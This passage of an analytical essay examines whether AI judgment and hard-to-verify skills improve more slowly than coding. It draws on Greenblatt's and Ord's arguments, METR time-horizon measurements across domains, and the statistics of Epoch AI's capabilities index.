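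Anthropic's numbers are still evidence against the idea that models aren't improving at less structured work. Performance rose on both measures within half a year, and the rise in open-ended sessions is probably too large for changes in workload and checking to fully explain. But the numbers don't show whether judgment is improving as fast as coding.

### Greenblatt's case that judgment improves more slowly

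Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research does make a claim about the relative speed at which AI improves at taste and judgment. He defines these as having good instincts and making good calls in cases that aren't straightforward. He includes taste in software engineering, which he often finds to be the main obstacle on loosely specified tasks and a major obstacle to code quality even when the specification is clear.

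He thinks progress is slower because taste in a field comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, or from reinforcement learning in that same field. He also thinks taste doesn't carry over very well from one field to another. In fields where companies do little reinforcement learning, taste would then improve about as fast as pretraining, which he thinks improves maybe two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

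If so, the lag would keep growing. Over a year, AI's taste would improve as much as its overall abilities do in four to six months, so taste would fall another six to eight months behind.

Greenblatt presents this as one possible story and reports no measurements of taste over time. His factor of two to three is an estimate for pretraining, so it applies to taste only if the story is right. Yin and colleagues found spillover from mathematics to conversation, which is a weak reason to expect more carryover than Greenblatt does.

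Evaluators could test the explanation by checking whether taste outside heavily trained fields jumps when a company pretrains a better base model and barely moves when it only adds more reinforcement learning. The explanation also implies that the rate of improvement can change. Greenblatt thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, in which case poor taste might become less of an obstacle fairly quickly.

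His time-horizon figures mainly concern level. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he put models' time horizon at around 20 times their time horizon on METR's tasks, and considered a factor well above 100 plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. If time horizons double every four months, a 20-fold gap is a lag of about 17 months.

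METR can score its own tasks, so much of the 17-month gap is between tasks that an AI can check for itself as it works and tasks that only an evaluator can check. The gap therefore isn't a 17-month lag in judgment. Greenblatt adds that many METR tasks that models still fail aren't typical software engineering.

Randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies are probably messier than METR's, but Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates a much smaller gap on them. He thinks models' time horizon on these tasks is a half to a third of their horizon on METR's, which is a lag of four to six months at the same doubling time. He also says the gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. If the ratio between two time horizons stays constant, both are doubling equally fast, so this observation fits a lower starting level better than a slower rate. It could still be consistent with slow progress in taste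 if most tasks at an AI company involve carrying out someone else's plan.

Greenblatt believes the time horizon on easily checked tasks is rising faster than exponentially, so the 20-fold gap may well be growing. A model that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length, so its time horizon eventually grows without limit. This also makes it hard to compare rates of improvement using time horizons, because a small gain in the ability to repair mistakes could multiply the time horizon where mistakes are easy to spot and barely change it where they aren't.

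Greenblatt also built a system to coordinate AI agents and used it on two enormous software projects that were easy to check. The agents often set bad priorities, but because they could keep testing and fixing the code, they still completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

On an AI research task, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and spent most of their time on small tweaks. The task involved improving something already well optimized, which would be hard for anyone. But it was easy to check too, so the result suggests that a checker helps much less when a task needs good ideas. Some of the apparent lag on hard-to-verify tasks may be a lag on tasks that need ideas, whether or not the results are easy to check. These are one person's impressions of a few projects at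 one time, so they are evidence only about the agents' level of performance, not how fast it improves.

In an interview later in 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt said that models could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers and that their taste was improving. He pointed out that companies can train models directly on small AI research problems, such as getting a small model to learn faster. He expects the resulting skill to carry over to real research fairly well, though not amazingly. By the logic of his earlier essay, taste in machine learning could then improve much faster than taste in fields where nobody can build such exercises, so "judgment" may not improve at a single rate.

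### Ord's doubts about skills without a checker

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, raises a more basic doubt in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He divides skills into those with verifiable rewards and "the others." When reasoning models arrived, training with automatic checks greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Ord says there isn't much of a theory of how AI would reach superhuman levels in the other skills. To train a model this way to run a cafe, he says, a company would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes.

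A one-off boost to verifiable skills doesn't imply that other skills improve more slowly afterward. The lack of a theory is a reason to worry that those other skills will improve slowly or hit a ceiling, but this is an argument about training methods, and Ord gives no measured rate for either group. Few measurements exist. Ord's interviewer, Wiblin (2026), counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. He says the best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as vending machine simulators and a real cafe with an AI manager.

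Ord also argues that progress on one test doesn't show how many more tests remain. Models went from a few percent on a well-known mathematics competition in late 2024 to nearly full marks by the end of 2025, but they still couldn't do a great deal of mathematics. He imagines a machine that can prove or disprove any statement in a microsecond. If it worked through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that an OpenAI model had recently disproved, so someone would still have to pick the interesting questions. Inventing whole new branches of mathematics is a further step. Ord said AI had not shown it could do this at all, though he allowed that it might come as little as a year after AI masters proofs.

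Greenblatt answered a similar objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He sees a continuum between the modest new ideas that models already produce in their proofs and the founding of a field such as group theory, and he thinks models are moving along it. If he is right, models seem to lack the ability to invent theories only because they are still low on that continuum.

Anthropic thinks research taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Ord draws the opposite lesson from the history of AI. People once thought that a machine that could master chess could do everything, then found that it still couldn't understand English. These accounts of the past are compatible, and neither gives a rate of improvement.

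Ord's argument also points to a limit in Anthropic's claim, which covers only the capabilities the company can measure. Skills that are hard to verify are usually hard to measure, so Anthropic is least likely to have a curve for the skills most likely to lag. The next-step test covers only choices made after someone has decided what to investigate. Anthropic describes choosing which problems to work on as the part of the job that humans still do, and it reports no measure of how well Claude does it.

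## METR's time horizons across different kinds of task

Unlike Anthropic's separate measures, METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, the time they take people. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied it to nine benchmarks in areas as different as mathematics contests and self-driving. Its results for computer use, in which an AI agent operates ordinary software by clicking and typing, are the clearest published case of models starting lower in one domain but improving about as fast as they did elsewhere.

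### Turning scores into working time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took between one second and 16 hours, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

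Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of working time as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of length divided the odds of success by roughly 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

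For the 2025 study, METR took benchmarks that already had published scores for many models and estimated how long their tasks take people. It ran almost no new experiments. Some of these time estimates were rough. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, METR assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on one researcher's experience preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, it increased the length of recorded demonstrations by more than a third because people complete only 72% of the tasks.

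METR could estimate both h and β for benchmarks with published results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups. If a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for h, since one number can't determine two unknowns. It then drew each trend through the models that had set a new record when they were released.

### Computer use was about two years behind

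On software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models in 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle, with a horizon of around 100 minutes that was doubling around every four months.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would lag by 21 to 27 months.

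This conversion assumes that software horizons had always doubled every four months, but they grew more slowly before 2024. Comparing when each curve reached the same level, as Loftus did with forgetting curves, avoids this assumption. In March 2025, the horizon for computer use was about one-fiftieth as long as those in domains with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, so it was one to four minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, already had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's software tasks, or three and a half by a later estimate. This method therefore also gives a lag of about two years or slightly more.

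The lag may have come mainly from inaccurate clicking rather than poor reasoning. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right step. METR notes that this might not explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where agents receive the structure of a web page and don't have to find everything by sight.

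In self-driving, by contrast, the time horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years. METR calculated the horizon from reports of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drives before the person behind the wheel takes over, and converted the distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

Tesla's record is imperfect evidence of how fast self-driving in general has improved. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Tesla drivers may also trust the software with harder roads as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is. But that bias would have to be enormous to make a doubling time of four months look like 20 months.

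### The study compares domains rather than degrees of verifiability

A program or an answer key can score almost everything in the study. For self-driving, the outcome is a driver taking over, which can be recorded without expert judgment. METR chose its own software tasks partly because they are easy to score. In Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says that software matters most for the risks METR worries about, that AI companies concentrate on it, and that automatic scoring is much easier there than for something like fiction. One of Rein's colleagues wouldn't call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all.

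The study therefore can't show whether models improve more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks. It does show that domains can differ for other reasons, since models were about two years behind at computer use even though a program could check the results. If models are also two years behind at judgment compared with code, the difficulty of checking judgment may not be the cause.

Self-driving is a less clear example. Anyone can see when a driver takes over, so checking is reliable, but each attempt requires a car and a journey. Progress may be slow partly because practice takes so much time and equipment, which is one of the things people mean by "hard to verify". It may also be slow because software that controls a car differs from the general-purpose models behind the other results.

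METR expects real work to be harder for models than benchmarks in the same domain, because benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. It says it doesn't know how large the difference is, or "whether it's a constant-factor or rate difference," that is, whether AI starts lower on real work or improves more slowly. This can't be determined from nine automatically scored benchmarks.

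### A wrong β changes the rate

The finding that computer use improved at a similar rate depends heavily on β. If all of a benchmark's tasks are about the same length, rearranging METR's formula gives

log₂ h = log₂ t + (log-odds of the score) / β

The same gain in log-odds equals twice as many doublings of the time horizon if β is half as large. Suppose a benchmark consists of two-minute tasks, and the best score rises from 25% to 75%.

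| Assumed β | Horizon at a score of 25% | Horizon at a score of 75% | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 seconds | 25 minutes | 7.3 doublings |
| 0.6 | 34 seconds | 7 minutes | 3.7 doublings |
| 1.2 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 1.8 doublings |

If the rise took a year, the doubling time would be anywhere from seven weeks to six and a half months.

METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks where it also had detailed results. LiveCodeBench's true β is much higher than 0.6, because length is only part of what makes its hard problems hard. Assuming 0.6 made the horizons of high-scoring models look much longer than they were and exaggerated the rate of improvement.

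On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, β was lower for the best models, which did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. According to the formula, assuming a β of 0.6 should therefore make their estimated horizons too short and the estimated rate of progress too slow. METR calls this error the opposite of the one on LiveCodeBench, although it describes the shortcut's trend as too steep in both cases. The shortcut's rate is wrong whichever description of the error is correct.

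METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, so it had to assume a value for β. If the true value was 0.3, computer use was improving about twice as fast as METR estimated, and if it was 1.2, about half as fast. METR acknowledges that it is highly uncertain about this benchmark in particular.

Errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the time horizons, not how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software data, allowing for people's failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the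 doubling time could be wrong too.

Errors of this size wouldn't remove the lag in computer use. Even if software horizons were 2.3 times too long and computer-use horizons 2.3 times too short, a 50-fold gap would still be more than ninefold after correction. That is about 13 months of progress if horizons double every four months. But the human times for computer use may be less accurate than METR's own, so the error could be larger.

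The choice of tasks affects the rate more. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its software suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because the time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The domain hadn't changed, so a difference of about 20% between two domains could easily come from the selection of tasks. The difference between software and Tesla's self-driving is far too large to be explained that way.

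### Computer use since 2025

METR's 2025 figures are still the standard ones for computer use, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cited them in November 2026. But newer test results allow a rough update.

OSWorld's median task takes a person about two minutes. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was completing 83.5% of tasks on a later version of the benchmark, which would leave little room to measure further progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by combining a policy document, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier claim. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

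If we assume that β is 0.6 and treat every task as taking the median time, METR's shortcut converts the two scores to horizons of about 13 minutes on the older benchmark and about 20 minutes on the newer one. METR's estimate for the best model on software that spring was at least 16 hours, some 50 to 75 times longer. The gap in 2025 was 40- to 100-fold, so computer use seems to have roughly kept pace with software.

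This agreement is encouraging but fragile. *OSWorld 2.0* groups its tasks by how long they take people, which allows a check of the assumed β. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 20% of tasks that take under 45 minutes and 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. Its success rate fell by about 0.2 log-odds units over more than one doubling of task length, so β was below 0.25 in this range. The model completed none of the tasks that take 163 minutes or more. No single β fits this pattern well, but each group had only 17 to 25 tasks, so a few more or fewer successes would change the pattern.

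Opus 4.7 failed most of even the shortest tasks, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies outside the range that the new benchmark measures well. A horizon of 10 or 20 minutes is an extrapolation, and the true gap with software tasks could be considerably larger.

The definition of success also matters. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit on the same tasks, so it often did much of the work but missed something the final result required. An employer with someone to finish the job would rate the model much higher than one who needs the task done without help.

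The time a task takes people was also a poor guide to how hard it would be for agents. Of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. A person can easily close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent works from occasional screenshots and may click where the pop-up used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

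### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon has a clear meaning only if longer tasks are harder. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28 (β below 0.25).

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, fails this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any in the benchmark. METR doesn't treat this as a horizon of 16 hours or more. A question about an hour of film may depend on two or three moments, and a person can skip to them.

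The price of a job can be just as poor a guide to whether a model will succeed at it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly related to how much the client paid.

Many judgment tasks could have the same problem. Choosing between two research projects might take an expert ten minutes or a week, and the ten-minute choice could be the harder one. A large study suggests that length matters much less for work graded by people than for software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from across the US economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Making a task ten times longer reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, well below METR's cutoff of 0.25. A similar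 fit to METR's software data gave a slope four times as steep.

Doubling times are hard to interpret when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, because a small gain in success rate then implies a large gain in time horizon. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%, a gain of about 0.44 log-odds units. At 0.08 log-odds units per doubling of task length, that is five or six doublings in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's four months for software.

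The order reverses if we measure progress by the change in success on tasks of a fixed length. With a β of 0.6 and a doubling every four months, the log-odds of success on a software task would rise by about 2.25 over the same 15 months, five times as much as on the worker-graded tasks. So the same results can support the claim that AI improved faster on worker-graded tasks than on software tasks, or much more slowly, depending on the measure.

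Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because when the curve of success rate against task length is almost flat, even a small shift in it can produce an extremely short doubling time. However, random disagreement among graders would shrink the apparent gain in success rates. It would also flatten the curve by a similar proportion, so the doubling time would change much less. The doubling time may therefore be the better measure if the curve is flat because of noisy grading, but it means very little if length really has little to do with difficulty.

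Even in software, a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

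Computer use was near the start of that range in 2025. If its tasks follow the same pattern, time horizons could grow from 2 minutes to 30 quite quickly without models becoming much more capable, and then grow more slowly. In that case, ability at computer use would have been improving more slowly in 2025, even though the doubling times were equal. But Fithian's result comes from METR's software tasks, and nobody has shown that it holds for computer use.

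### Slow domains are less likely to have a benchmark

METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the domains weren't a random sample. Benchmark builders usually want a test that models will soon begin to solve. If scores stay near zero for years, companies have little reason to report them and researchers move on to another test. METR thinks builders may therefore favor domains that are about to improve, which would make progress across domains look faster and more uniform than it is.

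METR's own requirements further narrowed the choice of benchmarks. It needed public scores for many leading models and a way to estimate how long tasks take people, and its main analysis left out domains where task length was only weakly related to difficulty. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly don't test. Tasks that require research judgment are also unlikely to meet these requirements, because their results take a lot of work to score and it is hard to assign them a standard working time.

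The self-driving data came from people using a product rather than from a benchmark, so they kept accumulating even if progress was too slow to interest benchmark builders. Self-driving also improved more slowly than any other domain in the study. This is what we would expect if benchmarks tended to miss slow progress, though one example can't show that other domains without benchmarks are equally slow.

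Selection affects which domains appear in the study, not how fast they improve, so it doesn't explain the result for computer use. But it does make that result a poor guide to other domains where AI is weak. METR had very few domains with short horizons, and said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cites the 2025 work and says that trends in other domains are similar but start from different levels. It also says that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

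The cross-domain comparison has become harder to update because the software tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on the suite behind that page, and people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks when METR revised it in January. As models approached the top of the suite's range, small choices in the analysis began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The correction therefore changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. If the gap between software and a weaker domain now appears to stop growing, that may only be because the software suite has too few hard tasks.

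*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The longer tasks raise the maximum time horizon METR can measure for software. The open-ended tasks include designing evaluations, for which METR can't estimate a time horizon because the models scored zero.

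## Epoch AI's capability index across domains

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The ECI requires only scores, so it can include tasks that nobody has timed, unlike METR's scale, which requires a human working time for every task. However, the ECI's formula hides any steady difference in how quickly domains improve, so the index is less useful for comparing their progress than it first appears.

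### One ability behind every benchmark

Old and new models rarely have scores on the same tests. The best models of 2023 would fail nearly every problem in today's hardest mathematics benchmarks, and today's models would get almost full marks on many tests that were useful in 2023. Models released in between have scores on some of each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses these overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the IRT formula:

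expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is capability, D is difficulty and α is discrimination, which Epoch AI calls the slope. A fitting program adjusts these numbers until the formula reproduces the observed scores as closely as possible. It does not use release dates.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the formula predicts the same scores if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's own estimate.

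Giving each model a single ability is a simplification, but it predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the index's 59 benchmarks, but a program or an answer key can mark most of them. The few that depend on judgment include GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which test paid professional work, and Lech Mazur Writing, which scores stories against a rubric. The index requires scores between 0% and 100%, so it leaves out tests that rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers, one of the most common ways to measure quality that a program can't check.

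Answer keys can also contain many errors. The original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. This works because mathematicians can find and count the errors. For a test of storytelling, it is much harder to say what share of the grades is wrong, or even what it would mean for a grade to be wrong.

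### How slow progress disappears into the slope

Suppose ability in some domain is always k times general ability plus a constant c:

domain ability = k · C + c

If k is 1 and c is negative, models start lower in this domain and improve at the same rate. If k is one-half, they improve half as fast. Now take a test in this domain with a true slope α and a true difficulty D. The log-odds of success are

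α · (k · C + c − D) = αk · (C − (D − c)/k)

The right-hand side has the same form as the index's formula. The fitting program will therefore give the test a slope of αk and a difficulty of (D − c)/k, and its predictions will be perfect. The fit will give no sign that models are worse at this kind of work or that they are improving at it more slowly.

If k is one-half and c is 60, judgment rises only from 125 to 135 when general ability rises from 130 to 150. A judgment test with a true slope of 0.2 and a true difficulty of 135 gives these models scores of 12% and 50%. The fitting program estimates a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, which reproduces both scores. A coding test with a true slope of 0.1 and a true difficulty of 150 would give the same scores with no lag in coding ability.

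A low slope could therefore reflect slow improvement rather than questions of mixed difficulty, the usual interpretation. Epoch AI's explanation of the index compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years for WeirdML and 11 months for ARC-AGI. We can't tell from the two slopes whether WeirdML's questions vary more in difficulty or models are learning its kind of work more slowly.

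Results on individual questions would help explain WeirdML's low slope. If the slope is low only because the questions vary in difficulty, each question should have a steep curve, with some becoming solvable earlier than others. If models are improving slowly, every question's curve should be shallow. The index uses average scores because many benchmarks don't publish question-level results. On a judgment test, shallow curves would still be ambiguous, since inconsistent graders also produce them.

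Only a constant k disappears completely. If judgment kept pace with general ability until 2024 and then fell behind, a single slope couldn't fit the scores from both periods, and newer models would score lower than the formula predicts. But this would show only on a benchmark that spans both periods. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years before models reach the top scores, so the fitting program can give the older judgment benchmarks one slope and the newer ones another.

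### What the mathematics and software indices can show

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says these can't show long-term differences in the rate of progress between domains, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

This is because Epoch AI calculates a model's mathematics index by keeping the slopes and difficulties from the general index and re-estimating only the model's capability from its mathematics scores. Suppose we made a judgment index the same way from the test in the example, with its fitted slope of 0.1 and difficulty of 150. A model that scored 12% on the test would get an index of 130, and one that scored 50% would get 150. The judgment index would rise by 20 points, just like the general index, although judgment had actually risen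 by only 10.

More test scores from either of two domains wouldn't show how a unit of ability in one compares with a unit in the other. Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks to build the cybersecurity index, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity, but it then followed the same procedure.

The indices show how models differ from each other. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a mathematics index within a point of their general index, a difference of less than a month of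 progress at the recent pace.

If that trend is real, Claude has been improving at mathematics faster than other companies' models, relative to its general ability. We can make this comparison because k is the same for every model and cancels out. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether models as a group are improving faster at mathematics than at anything else.

One-off jumps also remain visible. If a new training method made one company's models much better at mathematics, their mathematics index would jump above their general index.

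### The acceleration around 2024

We can also compare a domain's rate of improvement with its own earlier rate. If judgment improves k times as fast as general ability, it does so both before and after 2024, so k cancels when we divide the later rate by the earlier one. This ratio, the acceleration factor, therefore means the same thing in every domain, as long as each domain's scale has reasonably even units.

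Epoch AI calculated such factors in its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a pair of independent straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, and one was a straight line that could bend once. The other five curved upward, some only slightly. The most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

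A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the study compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a few observations would change which curve did best.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, several curves that bend upward forecast about as well as the two lines, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

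The study didn't directly test whether training on checkable tasks gives a one-off boost, after which progress returns to its old speed, because none of the eight curves had a jump followed by an unchanged rate. However, the fitted rates differ by a factor of two or three, which is evidence against that scenario, at least in mathematics and programming.

The three results are only partly independent, because the current ECI includes METR's time horizons and most of the tests behind the mathematics index. An acceleration in either would also raise the ECI.

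Earlier work puts the change at about the same time, though not quite when reasoning models arrived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on its own scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's acceleration to the same month, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models. When the Rosetta Stone paper tested its detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The 2026 study is better evidence because it tested its curves on data they hadn't been fitted to.

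Part of the acceleration could also come from a change in the tests. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. As these benchmarks entered the index, its measure of general capability shifted toward those tasks, and reasoning models would have pulled ahead faster than on the old mix of benchmarks.

### Verifiable fields are also the ones companies target

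WeirdML V2 was the only measure in the 2026 study that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Yet it is just as verifiable as the other measures, since a program checks the accuracy of the models' predictions.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual conditions may explain why the study found no acceleration on it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of work. If this explanation is right, having a way to check answers isn't enough to speed up progress, and companies also have to train models on similar tasks. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

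This makes the other three results harder to interpret. Mathematics and programming are easy to check, and AI companies also deliberately set out to improve them. Companies may have chosen them partly because they are easy to check, but programming is also very profitable and useful for AI research. At about the same time, models began writing out long reasoning before answering, which may help more with a proof than with a short story. Any of these could have made progress speed up in mathematics and programming but not in other fields.

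Claude's results are some evidence that a company's priorities affect what its models are good at, even when tasks are similarly easy to verify. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns left over after accounting for general capability. The largest pattern separated models good at acting on a computer from those good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the computer-use end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. Mathematics is at least as easy to check as coding, but Claude didn't excel at mathematics, which hadn't received the same investment. The pattern was only borderline significant, though it agrees with later results from the software and mathematics indices.

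The appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper tests targeting more directly. It compares models' estimated capability on nine recent benchmarks that major AI companies had used in their announcements and on ten that they hadn't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks the companies had used, equal to about two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

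This is mildly reassuring about companies gaming particular tests, but it is little evidence on whether targeted fields improve faster. In each comparison, the two groups of benchmarks shared one benchmark that set the scale for both, so the other benchmarks' slopes would mostly have absorbed a steady difference in rate. Many of the tests that companies ignored, such as video games and guessing where a photograph was taken, are also easy to score automatically.

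To separate the effects of verifiability and targeting, researchers would need acceleration factors for fields where companies work hard but can't easily check the results. Conversation may be one such field, since companies have long trained models on people's preferences between answers. If quality there also began to improve two or three times as fast in 2024, verifiability would look much less important. Researchers can't test this with the ECI because it excludes tests based on people's votes.

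### Correlated scores are compatible with different rates

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which could suggest that all abilities grow together. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 if models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

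Time alone can produce correlations like these. If a company releases one model a year for ten years, each better than the last at both coding and judgment, the rank correlation between the two skills will be exactly 1, even if the skills are unrelated and coding improves ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order.

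Comparing models of about the same age would remove most of this effect. If models unusually good at code for their date were also unusually good at judgment, the two skills would probably share a cause. A rank correlation still wouldn't show that the skills improve at the same rate, because it reflects only the order of the models.

The range of tests also makes it hard to compare verifiable tasks with hard-to-verify ones. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds high correlations across 56 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers topics as different as marketing and government, but every subject uses the same format and has an answer key. Epoch AI's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", which don't separate the two kinds of task either.

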